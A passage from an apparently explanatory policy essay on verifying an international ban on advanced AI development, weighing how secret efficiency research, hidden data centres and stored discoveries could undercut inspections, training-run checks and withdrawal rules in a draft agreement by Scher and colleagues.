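| 16 | 5,000 years | 500 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |

A small group with 16 chips is harmless on these figures even after a hundredfold gain, unless it passes its methods to someone with more hardware. A hidden site with 10,000 chips is much more worrying. Suppose it faces the five detection methods described earlier, each with a 20 percent chance of exposing it in a year. If its training run took eight years, the site would almost certainly be found before the run ended. A tenfold gain would shorten the run and cut the chance of catching it in that time to 59 percent, and a hundredfold gain would cut the chance to 9 percent. Agencies might also find the site while it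 was being built, but the other governments need time to respond.

A tenfold gain would take 24 years at the 1.1-fold annual rate the ban aims for, so slow progress despite the ban is tolerable for a long time. Inspectors could miss many small experiments and still meet Nitze's standard, as long as they kept secret progress slow and nobody made a sudden leap.

### Do checks on large training runs close the gap?

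Scher favours reviewing training runs, which could keep the group with 16 chips from using its discovery on any large monitored cluster. But this review would not apply to a secret data centre, where a state could both develop a method and use it.

Large efficiency gains would also weaken the review at declared sites, because inspectors would not examine runs below 10^22 FLOP. After a hundredfold gain, a run just under that limit would be equivalent to using the old methods with almost 10^24 FLOP, the most anyone may use for training. The verification body could lower the reporting limit, but only if it knew about the gain.

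Some discoveries may need no large training run. Scher and colleagues worry about innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or of the computation a model does when answering. Anyone with a copy of a powerful older model could apply them cheaply. They also mention that a new way of writing prompts could make an old model perform much better on an important test. A check on large training runs would miss all of these, so it closes most of the gap for methods that improve pretraining but much less of it for methods that get more out of existing models.

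### Discoveries saved for later

A violator may also not intend to use its discoveries while the agreement lasts. A government could keep 20 researchers working in secret for ten years, store everything they found, and never train a forbidden model. It would pass every check on large training runs. If the agreement then collapsed, the government could use the new methods in data centres it had declared and opened to inspectors.

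With 100,000 H100s, a government that had kept the rules would need ten months for the run of 10^27 FLOP, while one with a secret tenfold gain would need 29 days. Nitze's standard becomes hard to apply here because the time available to respond depends on when the agreement fails, which could be next week, rather than on how fast the violator can work in secret. Each government would also have a reason to build up its own store in case its rival was doing so, and that fear alone could make the agreement more likely to fail.

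This is a good argument for trying to detect small-scale research, although stored discoveries may be worth less than they seem. The researchers could not have tested them in very large models, where some would probably fail. If the tenfold gain came from many equal improvements and half of them failed, a gain of about 3.2-fold would remain, and the training run would take three months. The government would have to find out which half had failed while its rivals were also racing to train.

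Large states could also move quickly without any secret research. A million H100s could finish the same run in 29 days with the old methods. A tenfold efficiency gain saved up from secret research would cut that to three days, or let the state train a model with ten times the effective compute in the same 29 days. Scher and colleagues accept that keeping AI chips may leave other countries little time to stop a violator. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its chips and the factories that make them, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

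The draft agreement requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over its large clusters or permanently disable them under supervision. These requirements are meant to slow the country down, but a government that wanted to use a secret store of research would have strong reason to ignore the notice period and keep its chips.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would make stored discoveries much less useful without anyone having to find them. But neither would work on hidden chips, and a government that wrongly believed its rival was cheating could shut down an entire country's AI services.
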